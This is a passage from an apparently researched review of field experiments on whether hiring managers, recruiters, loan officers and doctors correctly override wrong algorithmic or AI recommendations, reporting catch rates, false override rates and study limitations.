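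A manager might also make more exceptions because that month's green applicants were unusually weak. To check this, the researchers compared green and yellow applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later with the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. If the exceptions were wise, the people hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Passed-over greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance. The comparison may slightly overstate the test's accuracy, because the applicants managers came back for were probably among the better ones.

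A more basic objection is that managers may care about something other than tenure. They might knowingly hire somebody who will leave sooner but work faster. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, for about a quarter of all hires. Workers hired by managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher completed 0.11 fewer tasks an hour, against an average of about 8.4. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data rule out all but a tiny gain in speed, so managers probably weren't deliberately trading tenure for speed. Output per hour doesn't measure qualities like accuracy or patience with customers, and firms recorded it only for people who had finished training.

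The study shows that many managers made too many exceptions, but it doesn't show that they should have made none. The firms also couldn't have relied on the test alone. Nearly half of applicants were rated green and only 19% were hired, so someone still had to choose among the greens. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's impressions may be more useful for jobs that require skill or teamwork.

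### Candidates whom screeners would have rejected

In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) studied hiring for a more skilled job, software engineering at a large company. The company trained an algorithm on several years of past applications to predict from a résumé who would get an offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored roughly 40,000 applications and flagged about 800 candidates with at least a 10% chance of an offer.

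Half of the flagged candidates, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. Experienced screeners reviewed the others' résumés as usual, without knowing the algorithm's predictions. They approved about 50%, and another 20% or so withdrew. The automatic interviews therefore went to an extra 30% of candidates whom screeners would have rejected, most often for lack of qualifications. Interviewers didn't know how any candidate had been selected.

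These extra candidates passed their interviews 37% of the time. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners had chosen, so the screeners' choices among flagged candidates were, if anything, slightly worse than random. The extra candidates were also more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they added and deleted more lines of code per day than other hires, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Lines of code are a crude measure of productivity, though colleagues reviewed all code for quality.

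The extra candidates were more likely to have attended a less prestigious college and to lack work experience or an employee referral. Interviewers rated them about the same as other candidates for general aptitude but higher for leadership and cultural fit, two qualities that people might expect a human reader to judge better than a program.

In the results so far, screeners hadn't seen the algorithm's choice, so they weren't overriding it. In another part of the experiment, they learned that the algorithm had recommended a candidate and then said whether they agreed. They agreed in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when they judged without knowing the algorithm's choice, although nobody had told them how well the algorithm worked. Deferring was probably sensible, because the screeners' own ratings added no predictive value once Cowgill accounted for the algorithm's score, though they did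 predict who would pass when used alone. Screeners also had little reason to disagree, since these candidates would get an interview anyway. The figures come from an unfinished draft, so their exact sizes are less certain than those in Hoffman and colleagues' study.

### A test in college admissions

Experts don't always shift their judgments towards a score they see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. The setting differs from hiring, since a university assembling a varied class has different aims from an employer filling a job.

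Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. The models scored 73% of applicants differently, by about two points on average. For each applicant, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, with no warning about uncertainty. The experiment therefore tests whether an arbitrary difference between models changes decisions, not whether people respond to a display of uncertainty.

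Showing the higher of the two scores raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Larger gaps between the scores didn't produce consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so showing the higher score could still make admission about a quarter more likely.

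The officers may have ignored the scores, or used them but discounted small differences. They also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a guide to where to focus. Cowgill's screeners had only a résumé and a plain recommendation to interview. Because there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit, the experiment can't show whether the officers corrected bad scores.

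### Recruiters and AI interviews

Newer systems interview applicants as well as reading their résumés. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested one made by the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the four authors work. For four technical jobs, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw the résumé and an automated résumé score, while others also saw the AI's report on the interview. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiters had chosen them.

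The pass rate was 46% for candidates chosen with the report and 29% for the others. The margin of error is wide, because only 140 people reached this stage. Recruiters with the report chose people with lower résumé scores but better demonstrated skills, so they were willing to depart from one automated score when they had better evidence from another source. A second experiment made the AI interview part of the application for a junior engineering job. The gap there was 20 points, but it could be chance because there were only 70 finalists.

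In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. The jobs were in customer service (Chicago Booth, *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, 2026). Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%. The AI collected evidence but didn't recommend a decision, so recruiters had no recommendation to override.

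In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately gave the same 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs in the United States. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a year later. Recruiters' scores changed with the time of day and depended heavily on the applicant's first answer. This extends Cowgill's result from résumés to interviews. However, most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool, so some applicants may have found jobs partly because other employers' software also scored them highly.

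None of these three studies shows recruiters rejecting an AI's choice of candidates. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) comes closer. It uses records of 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, recruiters received a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they could check or skip before doing their own search. The table gives women's chance of selection divided by men's, so 1 means equal chances.

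| | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list: contacted from it | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who checked the list: found by their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters' selections from the list were more balanced than the AI's top choices, even though the site hid names, photographs and gender. But recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. The better balance in their later searches may therefore reflect the kind of vacancy. Kaya and Bogers also have no data on who was hired, so they can't tell whether a more balanced list was a better one.

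An earlier field experiment suggests that recruiters may check less carefully as the AI improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés with AI help of varying quality. According to Kaya and Bogers' summary, experienced recruiters did better with the lower-quality AI.

### What happened to the people nobody hired

Selective labels are a serious problem in all this research, because researchers can observe job performance only for people who were hired. Hoffman and colleagues could follow passed-over applicants only if the same firm hired them later. Aka and colleagues looked up applicants on LinkedIn five months later and found new jobs for 41% of those shortlisted, 21% of those who failed the AI interview and 16% of those who never completed it. Avery and colleagues also followed applicants whether or not the original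 employer hired them. But finding a job elsewhere reflects what other employers thought of an applicant and doesn't measure how well that person would have done the original job.

No study here gives a catch rate or a false override rate for recruiters. To calculate them, an employer would have to show recruiters the AI's recommendation, record their decisions, and then try out a random sample of the applicants they turned down. Employers could do this much more easily than courts could, since interviewing an unsuitable candidate takes only a few hours of staff time. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, says researchers should also check whether recruiters defer to the system more for some groups of applicants than for others. It cautions that the existing field results don't show that less discretion is always better.

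## Can loan officers tell which credit-model decisions are wrong?

A loan officer can partly follow a credit model's recommendation by lending a little more or less than the recommended amount. The lender also learns fairly soon whether borrowers pay on time, but only for approved loans.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 firms that sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later, which makes the firms lenders even though they charge no interest. All of them used Credit2B, a platform that pools its members' payment records. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time, and the platform turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line, the most the customer should be allowed to owe.

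At first, many lenders either had to follow the recommendation strictly or needed a senior manager's approval to depart from it. On 30 November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider, set at the recommended credit line, which they could move up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The new figure then appeared in the credit report that most lenders needed for loan approval, so they could override the recommendation and still have the required document. Neither group knew about the experiment.

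### What lenders did with the slider

The platform didn't save the slider's movements, so Costello and her co-authors inferred them from the gap between the recommended line and what each customer actually owed. Before the experiment, this gap averaged about 51% of the line in both groups. It then grew by about 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less and doesn't show how the model would have done alone.

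Lenders with the slider didn't lend noticeably more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases. Before the change, more than half of their credit went to customers with scores above 80 out of 100, and afterwards more of it went to customers with lower scores. Their largest overrides favoured customers they thought the model had rated too low.

On average, these overrides seem to have helped. The share of customers' debts that became overdue within a month fell by 13% more for lenders with the slider than for the others. Their customers' debts also became less likely to go to a collection agency, and the customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by two to three points more.

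These results measure how each lender's December customers changed over the next two months, not how many paid late overall. Lenders with the slider had just moved credit towards customers with low scores, and businesses in a bad spell often recover without anyone predicting it. Such recoveries could explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, because the gains were confined to particular types of customer.

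### Customers the model knew little about

The improvement came mainly from private companies without accounts on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with such accounts. Costello and colleagues conclude that discretion helps where the model has little information. Lenders were also more likely to have written notes about the customers for whom they departed furthest from the recommendation. One note included a customer's promise, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys".

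Companies without social media may differ from others in many ways, so the model's lack of information isn't the only possible explanation. The researchers also hadn't registered these comparisons in advance. As a check, they used a machine-learning method to search for the customers for whom lending had changed most, and found a similar group.

Discretion made credit results worse for customers who bought from many suppliers. These customers paid late more often when their lenders had the slider, and their Experian scores fell by 1.2 points more. Suppliers were probably offering generous credit to win business. Orders rose by 68% more for lenders with the slider, so a supplier might reasonably have accepted some late payments. As in the bail studies, the reviewer has a goal that the model's prediction leaves out, which is the omitted payoff problem.

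The orders figure needs caution, though. It comes partly from customers' own projections, and such a large rise is hard to square with unchanged total lending. It also covers each lender as a whole, so nobody can tell whether the extra orders came from the customers who paid late. And two months is a short time in which to judge any lending policy. (Costello also sits on the platform's advisory board.)

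### Contradictions that officers could see

Reviewers can also catch mistakes without private information. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had people and an algorithm evaluate loan applications together in a field experiment. They varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone, a result called complementarity. This held in all four conditions, according to the journal's *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

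In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview, Tian Lu says the researchers showed some evaluators the main factors behind the recommendation, which helped them notice when the factors didn't fit together. To give an invented example, the model might recommend rejecting an applicant whose listed factors are mostly steady income and prompt repayment. The article's introduction describes officers as having been "encouraged to critically evaluate" recommendations, but Lu doesn't mention an instruction to be sceptical when describing the method.

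When evaluators saw the factors, more of their overrides improved the decision, though they didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often. In signal detection terms, they got better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones without becoming more ready to override. Lu says the algorithm was already highly accurate and the gains came from a fairly small set of cases. Evaluators who disagreed too much made the results worse, as the break-even rule predicts for an accurate algorithm.

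Explanations may not be enough by themselves. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a two-stage experiment with a large Asian microloan company and found that evaluators added no value when they had only a large volume of information or only the machine's explanations, but did when they had both. This is less encouraging than the result of *The Power of Disagreement*, where every condition produced some gain, but in both studies explanations helped people use what they knew.

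One reason may be that people don't know when to act on their private information. The special issue's introduction describes three demand-prediction experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025). Participants tended to give the algorithm's advice the same weight in every case, so they followed it too closely when they knew something important and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which facts the algorithm had used reduced the problem. A loan officer who knows that the model has already counted an applicant's debts has less reason to count them again.

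The effect on fairness that Lu describes is that evaluators rejected fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving many more who would default. This helps people who would otherwise have been refused, but it doesn't show whether gaps between groups of borrowers shrank. At one Chinese company that lends against cars, staff offered borrowers from elsewhere smaller loans than local borrowers for the same collateral. Chen, Dong and colleagues found in *Does FinTech Reduce Human Biases?* that giving staff credit scores had no effect on this bias. A European Commission experiment with bank staff tested whether reviewers correct recommendations that discriminate.

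### Half an hour with the borrower

Lenders use the term "soft information" for facts that are hard to put in a database, which officers gather by talking to borrowers or visiting them. It is often private information in the sense used so far. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied its use at a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small business owners. The company's AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

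The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them. It suggested terms even when it recommended rejection, so the researchers could compare its terms with the officers'.

| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | ¥126,947 | ¥161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Length | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

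The officers' overrides were thus mostly generous. The company told the researchers that officers rarely rejected an applicant whom the AI had approved. Average profit was ¥13,153 per loan under the officers' decisions, compared with an estimated ¥12,109 under the AI's recommendations. But officers did worse than the AI on about 43% of loans, and on average they added only 0.2 percentage points to profit as a share of the amount lent.

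The researchers looked for conditions in which officers contributed more or less to profit, using the notes officers had to write to justify each decision and details such as where the officer and borrower came from. The last column shows how officers' contribution to profit differed from their contribution on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

| | Share of loans | Difference |
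|---|---|---|
| *Soft information* | | |
| Officer wrote a long note | 25% | +0.4 |
| Note discussed the business's prospects | 14% | +0.2 |
| Note mentioned support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.5 |
| Note explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.4 |
| Existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34% | +0.2 |
| *Officers' interests* | | |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.0 |
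| Remote area, where officers supervised sales staff less | 13% | −0.6 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than usual that day | 41% | −0.7 |

One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. A model could hardly learn this from bank records, and it is directly relevant to whether the lender will be repaid. But the differences are modest. On a ¥100,000 loan, a note about family support was associated with about ¥460 more profit from the officer's changes.

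### Did the officers earn more, or just lend more?

Nobody knows how these loans would have turned out on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues estimated the outcomes. In one of their examples, the AI recommended a credit line of ¥100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew ¥100,000 and repaid it, which earned the lender ¥5,933. Because the AI's line was half as large, the researchers assume the borrower would have drawn only ¥50,000, for a profit of ¥3,491.

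The officer's decision earned ¥2,442 more than the AI's would have, but only because the loan was twice as big. Each ¥100 lent earned ¥5.93 on the officer's terms and would have earned ¥6.98 on the AI's. The calculation also leaves out what the company might have earned under the AI's decision by lending the other ¥50,000 to somebody else. Across the whole sample, the difference between officers and AI came mainly from the size of the credit line.

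This affects the soft information results too. If good news about a borrower's family leads an officer to approve a larger credit line, estimated profit rises even if the officer is no better than the AI at choosing borrowers. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming that borrowers would draw the same amount whatever their limit, as long as the AI's limit allowed it. Only two of the five signs of soft information still made a significant difference, while all three factors related to officers' interests did.

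In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu (2026) objects most strongly to another assumption, that a borrower who defaulted would also have defaulted on the AI's terms. For example, a shopkeeper might have been able to repay the ¥50,000 that the AI recommended, but default on the ¥150,000 that the officer lent her. The calculation would treat the AI's smaller loan as a default too, which would hide much of the harm the override did. Chen and colleagues found broadly similar results when they used only loans without a default, but this check leaves out the cases that worry Liu.

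Actual losses of principal were very rare at this company, so the assumption may not distort its profits much. Losses were rare partly because the company may pressure borrowers by contacting their relatives and business associates, and because China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy. An officer who lends too much could therefore do more harm to the borrower than to the lender, and a study of profits wouldn't show that harm.

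Liu also points out that the data include only approved loans, so they omit cases where an officer learned something worrying and turned the applicant down. If officers approve applicants mainly when they have heard good news, the estimated value of soft information is probably too high. He expects the opposite bias for conflicts of interest, where the true damage may be larger than estimated because the missing rejections probably come from the less lenient officers.

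### When officers want something else

The Zhejiang finding that officers' own interests influenced their decisions is thus better supported than the rest of the results. Officers may have been more lenient with applicants from their home province. The company had also installed a large screen to pressure officers by showing how many applications each of them had processed. Those who had fallen behind had a reason to approve loans quickly.

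In July 2024 the company began to evaluate officers equally on their default rate and their number of approvals. Before then, it had not formally considered the quality of their loans. In the second half of the year, loans to people from the officer's home province and loans from remote areas no longer did significantly worse. Notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains than before. But the losses associated with falling behind colleagues grew, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half of the evaluation.

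The new evaluation may not explain all of the improvement. The company had no comparison group that kept the old rules, and around the same time it separated the officers' department from the one that solicits applications, which could have reduced the pressure to approve loans.

Competition can also lead officers to act against the lender's interest. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report a randomised experiment in car lending that compared algorithmic with human underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to lend). The algorithmic loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. People and machines did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the study, human underwriters did worse partly because they underpriced loans to win customers, and partly because they handled complex cases badly.

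The suppliers in Costello's experiment also took more credit risk with customers they were competing for. They may have recovered any losses through sales of goods, but a car lender has no such second source of income. Jansen and colleagues measured profit directly and found that winning more business didn't make up for the cheap loans. Their experiment compared two separate ways of making the decision, so it doesn't show that overrides are harmful.

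The difficulty with complex cases appears in Zhejiang too. Officers' contribution was 1.5 points lower for borrowers who already had loans from other institutions, the largest difference in the study. Chen and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, arguing that officers should have known to leave such cases to the AI. But the officers may instead have found it hard to work out what several debts meant for repayment. Liu's earlier study (2022) of a Chinese small business lender, which Chen and colleagues summarise, found that officers used fewer facts than a machine-learning model and gave too much weight to the most noticeable ones.

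### When the model's data go out of date

A credit model learns from past borrowers. If interest rates jump, an industry collapses or the lender starts serving a new kind of customer, the old patterns may no longer hold, and people often defend human underwriters as protection against this. The break-even rule gives the argument some support. Rearranged, it says that review improves accuracy when the algorithm's error rate is high enough:

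e > s / (c + s)

The reviewer in the earlier worked example catches 40% of errors and overturns 10% of correct recommendations, so she improves accuracy only if more than 20% of recommendations are wrong. If conditions change and the model's error rate rises from 10% to 30%, she corrects 120 errors in 1,000 cases and introduces 70, raising accuracy from 70% to 75%.

That assumes she is as good at spotting errors as before. She may hear that a customer has lost its main contract long before the loss appears in any payment record. But her experience comes from the same period as the model's data, so her sense of which borrowers are safe could also go out of date. She may also be slow to realise that the model has got worse, because loans take months to go bad. Lay people in Green and Chen's loan task couldn't judge the algorithm's performance even when they learned every outcome immediately.

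The Zhejiang company acted on this argument. Officers made all its decisions until 2020, and from 2021 an AI system made them without human involvement. In mid-2023 the company brought officers back. Regulators had recently capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover expected losses, and competition was pushing the company towards a wider range of small businesses.

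However, a rate cap changes which loans are worth making, but doesn't necessarily change how borrowers behave. When officers approved so many applicants whom the AI had rejected, they may have been correcting a standard that had become too strict for the company's new aims, much as the Dane County judge did with cash bail. The company could have fixed this by changing the AI's cutoff. Officers are harder to replace if the model has started to rank borrowers in the wrong order, but the study doesn't test whether it had.

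Costello's experiment also covers a related case, customers who were new to a lender. The model had fewer past transactions between the two firms to learn from, and lenders told the researchers that they investigated new customers thoroughly. Lenders with the slider departed further from the recommendation for new customers than for established ones, but the improvement in payments was not significantly larger. Scarce data are also a milder problem than misleading data, because a model with little history can still be right about how businesses generally behave.

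Neither field study shows whether officers do better than a model in a downturn, because Costello and her co-authors followed payments for two months and the Zhejiang loans all date from a single year. A lender could find out by letting officers override the model's recommendations on a random half of its applications, and continuing to do so through a downturn.

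## Do doctors reject wrong AI diagnoses?

Medical researchers can easily plant errors because they have old scans whose diagnosis is already known. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and were shown a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

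| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the catch rate, which counts only overrides that ended in the right category. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as inexperienced ones and didn't change more of the correct suggestions to wrong ones, so they were better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones, not just more willing to disagree.

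Accepting every suggestion would have given the right answer for 70% of those 40 mammograms. On these figures, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. If the suggestions had been 90% accurate and the radiologists' two rates had stayed the same, even the very experienced group would have got about 79% right, compared with 90% from accepting every suggestion.

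The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, Diagnostic Imaging reports, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a smaller experiment from 2025, includes that comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 scans of brain arteries both with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had only about three people, but the false alarms clearly changed what the inexperienced readers reported.

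Radiologists can check a false alarm by examining what the AI marked, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, so some of the harm came before they judged what they saw.

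Training also mattered in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026). When an AI tool suggested the wrong diagnosis, fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time and trainees were never right. But these figures come from only about ten decisions.

### Explanations of a biased model

A doctor might catch more errors if the AI showed its reasons. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to The Hospitalist, they surveyed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with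 explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models that made the predictions. One model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its explanation highlighted body fat as the part of the image it had used.

| | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Biased AI, no explanation | 61.7% |
| Biased AI, with explanation | 63.9% |

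These figures are derived from those in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). A normal version of the AI raised accuracy by up to 4.4 percentage points, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians Struggle to Spot Biases in AI Diagnostic Model Despite Explanatory Data*. The biased version therefore lowered accuracy by much more than the normal version raised it, and explanations reversed only about a fifth of that drop.

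Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* notes that the researchers meant the bias to be obvious, so clinicians may find subtler bias even harder to spot. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlighted patch of fat shows which area the model used, but the clinician still has to work out that fat is a poor reason to diagnose heart failure and that the prediction deserves less weight.

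The loan evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* did make better overrides when they saw the main factors behind a recommendation. Their task may have been easier, because spotting a contradiction between listed facts, such as income and repayment history, takes less interpretation than reading a highlighted image. The loan algorithm was also highly accurate, while Jabbour and colleagues chose models that were systematically wrong about certain patients.

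### An AI system that slowly fails

Hospitals also expect doctors to notice if an AI system stops working properly. Schlicker and colleagues simulated this in their heart-sound experiment, which they ran between October 2023 and May 2024 and published in November 2026. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing.

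The researchers edited the AI's outputs so that its reliability fell from 90% to zero over four blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, they also paired each recording with a picture of a different one, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI output in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the errors. Random guessing would have caught about half. The earlier comparison with unassisted answers showed that participants could have done better by ignoring the AI. Half of them classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these first answers didn't fall significantly over the four blocks.

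Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned it without prompting, and only 37.5% did when asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants were not told the right answers, so they could detect the decline only by trusting what they heard when the AI disagreed.

Answering first, a form of cognitive forcing, was meant to help with that. But in the last block, participants who answered first ended with 52.1% correct, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's output first. The effect differed significantly between blocks, but on a rough calculation from the published averages and their spread, the gap in the last block could be due to chance. So the experiment is good evidence that answering first didn't help, and weaker evidence that it did harm. Agudo and colleagues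 also found that answering first made little difference to people's final verdicts.

One possible reason, which Schlicker and colleagues offer tentatively, is that participants began to doubt themselves. Among those who answered first, confidence in the first answer fell as the experiment went on, although these answers were no less accurate than before. This confidence also fell sooner than trust in the AI. People who keep disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate may well conclude that their own hearing is the problem.

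They also list several limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so the study can't rule out order effects. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's failure from that of the mismatched pictures. Participants had no patient to examine and almost no other clinical information. Real faults may be subtler or come and go, and real doctors are often tired or short of time. The large share of students is less of a concern, because experience didn't affect the results.

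### Doctors who keep their own answer

In a 2021 pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners judged skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but when the advice was wrong, only 10% of them correctly disagreed with it. Those who knew more dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice.

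Specialists deferred to wrong AI diagnoses far less often in a larger study. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". The dermatologists gave a first answer, saw the AI's rating and could then revise their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its 24 ratings were wrong.

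When a dermatologist's first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer 85.6% of the time. This looks like good evidence that experts can resist bad advice. But when the first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it only 10% of the time. The study's published counts give the full picture:

| | AI wrong (1,115 ratings) | AI right (4,237 ratings) |
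|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 569 (51%) | 2,853 (67%) |
| Final answer right | 490 (44%) | 2,986 (70%) |

By the same measures as for other reviewers, the dermatologists caught 44% of the AI's errors and overrode 30% of its correct ratings, for a d′ of about 0.4. Most of this discrimination came from the opinions they had formed before seeing the AI's rating. They abandoned 14% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and only 10% of their wrong answers when it was right. Küper and colleagues did find that people moved their ratings slightly further towards correct advice than towards wrong advice, so they distinguished a little between the two.

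The dermatologists' overall accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%, while the AI alone was right on 79% of the cases. The scoring makes the dermatologists look somewhat worse than a yes-or-no question would, because any answer between 41 and 60 on the 100-point scale counted as wrong. They also saw only pictures and could not examine the patients.

Clinicians did better in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026). The 68 participants, mostly nurses, read short cases with recommendations written by a language model. They rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the correct ones, a d′ of about 1.0. A wrong diagnosis in a written case may be easier to recognise than a wrong rating of an ambiguous picture. More than half of the recommendations were wrong, and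 participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct, which rarely happens so quickly in practice.

Cardiologists also rejected correct AI advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), Playford, Brescacin and colleagues had five cardiologists read heart ultrasounds from 200 patients, 100 of whom had a severely narrowed aortic valve. An AI system flagged all 100, but cardiologists who saw its output overrode it for 16.2% of these patients and missed the diagnosis. Without the AI output, they missed 20.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

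The cardiologists did read the scans 24% faster with the AI. The study's design may partly explain the AI's perfect score, because the system uses the same kinds of measurement that the study used to define severe disease. The AI also flagged 18 of the 50 patients with moderate narrowing, so a cardiologist had some reason not to accept every alarm. Two of the study's authors work for the company that makes the system.

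### Why AI predictions didn't help radiologists on average

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026; working paper 2023) studied a real AI system's own errors rather than planted ones. The system, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and estimates the probability of various abnormalities from a chest X-ray. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and showed them cases from 324 past patients.

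Radiologists saw each X-ray under one of four conditions: alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's predictions, or with both. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. This avoids the selective labels problem, but the five experts may sometimes be wrong.

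By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions closed 18% of the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's, but didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. The patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, so they did have useful information that the AI had not used.

On average, the gains and losses from AI predictions cancelled out. The predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist would otherwise have been unsure. They did harm when they were uncertain, and when the radiologist would otherwise have been confident that nothing was wrong.

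Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how radiologists combine two opinions. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability. The version that fits the data best is:

radiologist's final log-odds = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

The AI's evidence is the log-odds of its prediction minus the log-odds of the abnormality's usual frequency. The first mistake is that radiologists give this evidence a weight of only 0.26, which is too low compared with the weight they give their own opinion. By itself, this mistake would only limit the benefit of the AI, because a radiologist who adjusts their opinion in the right direction but not far enough still does better than one who never saw the prediction.

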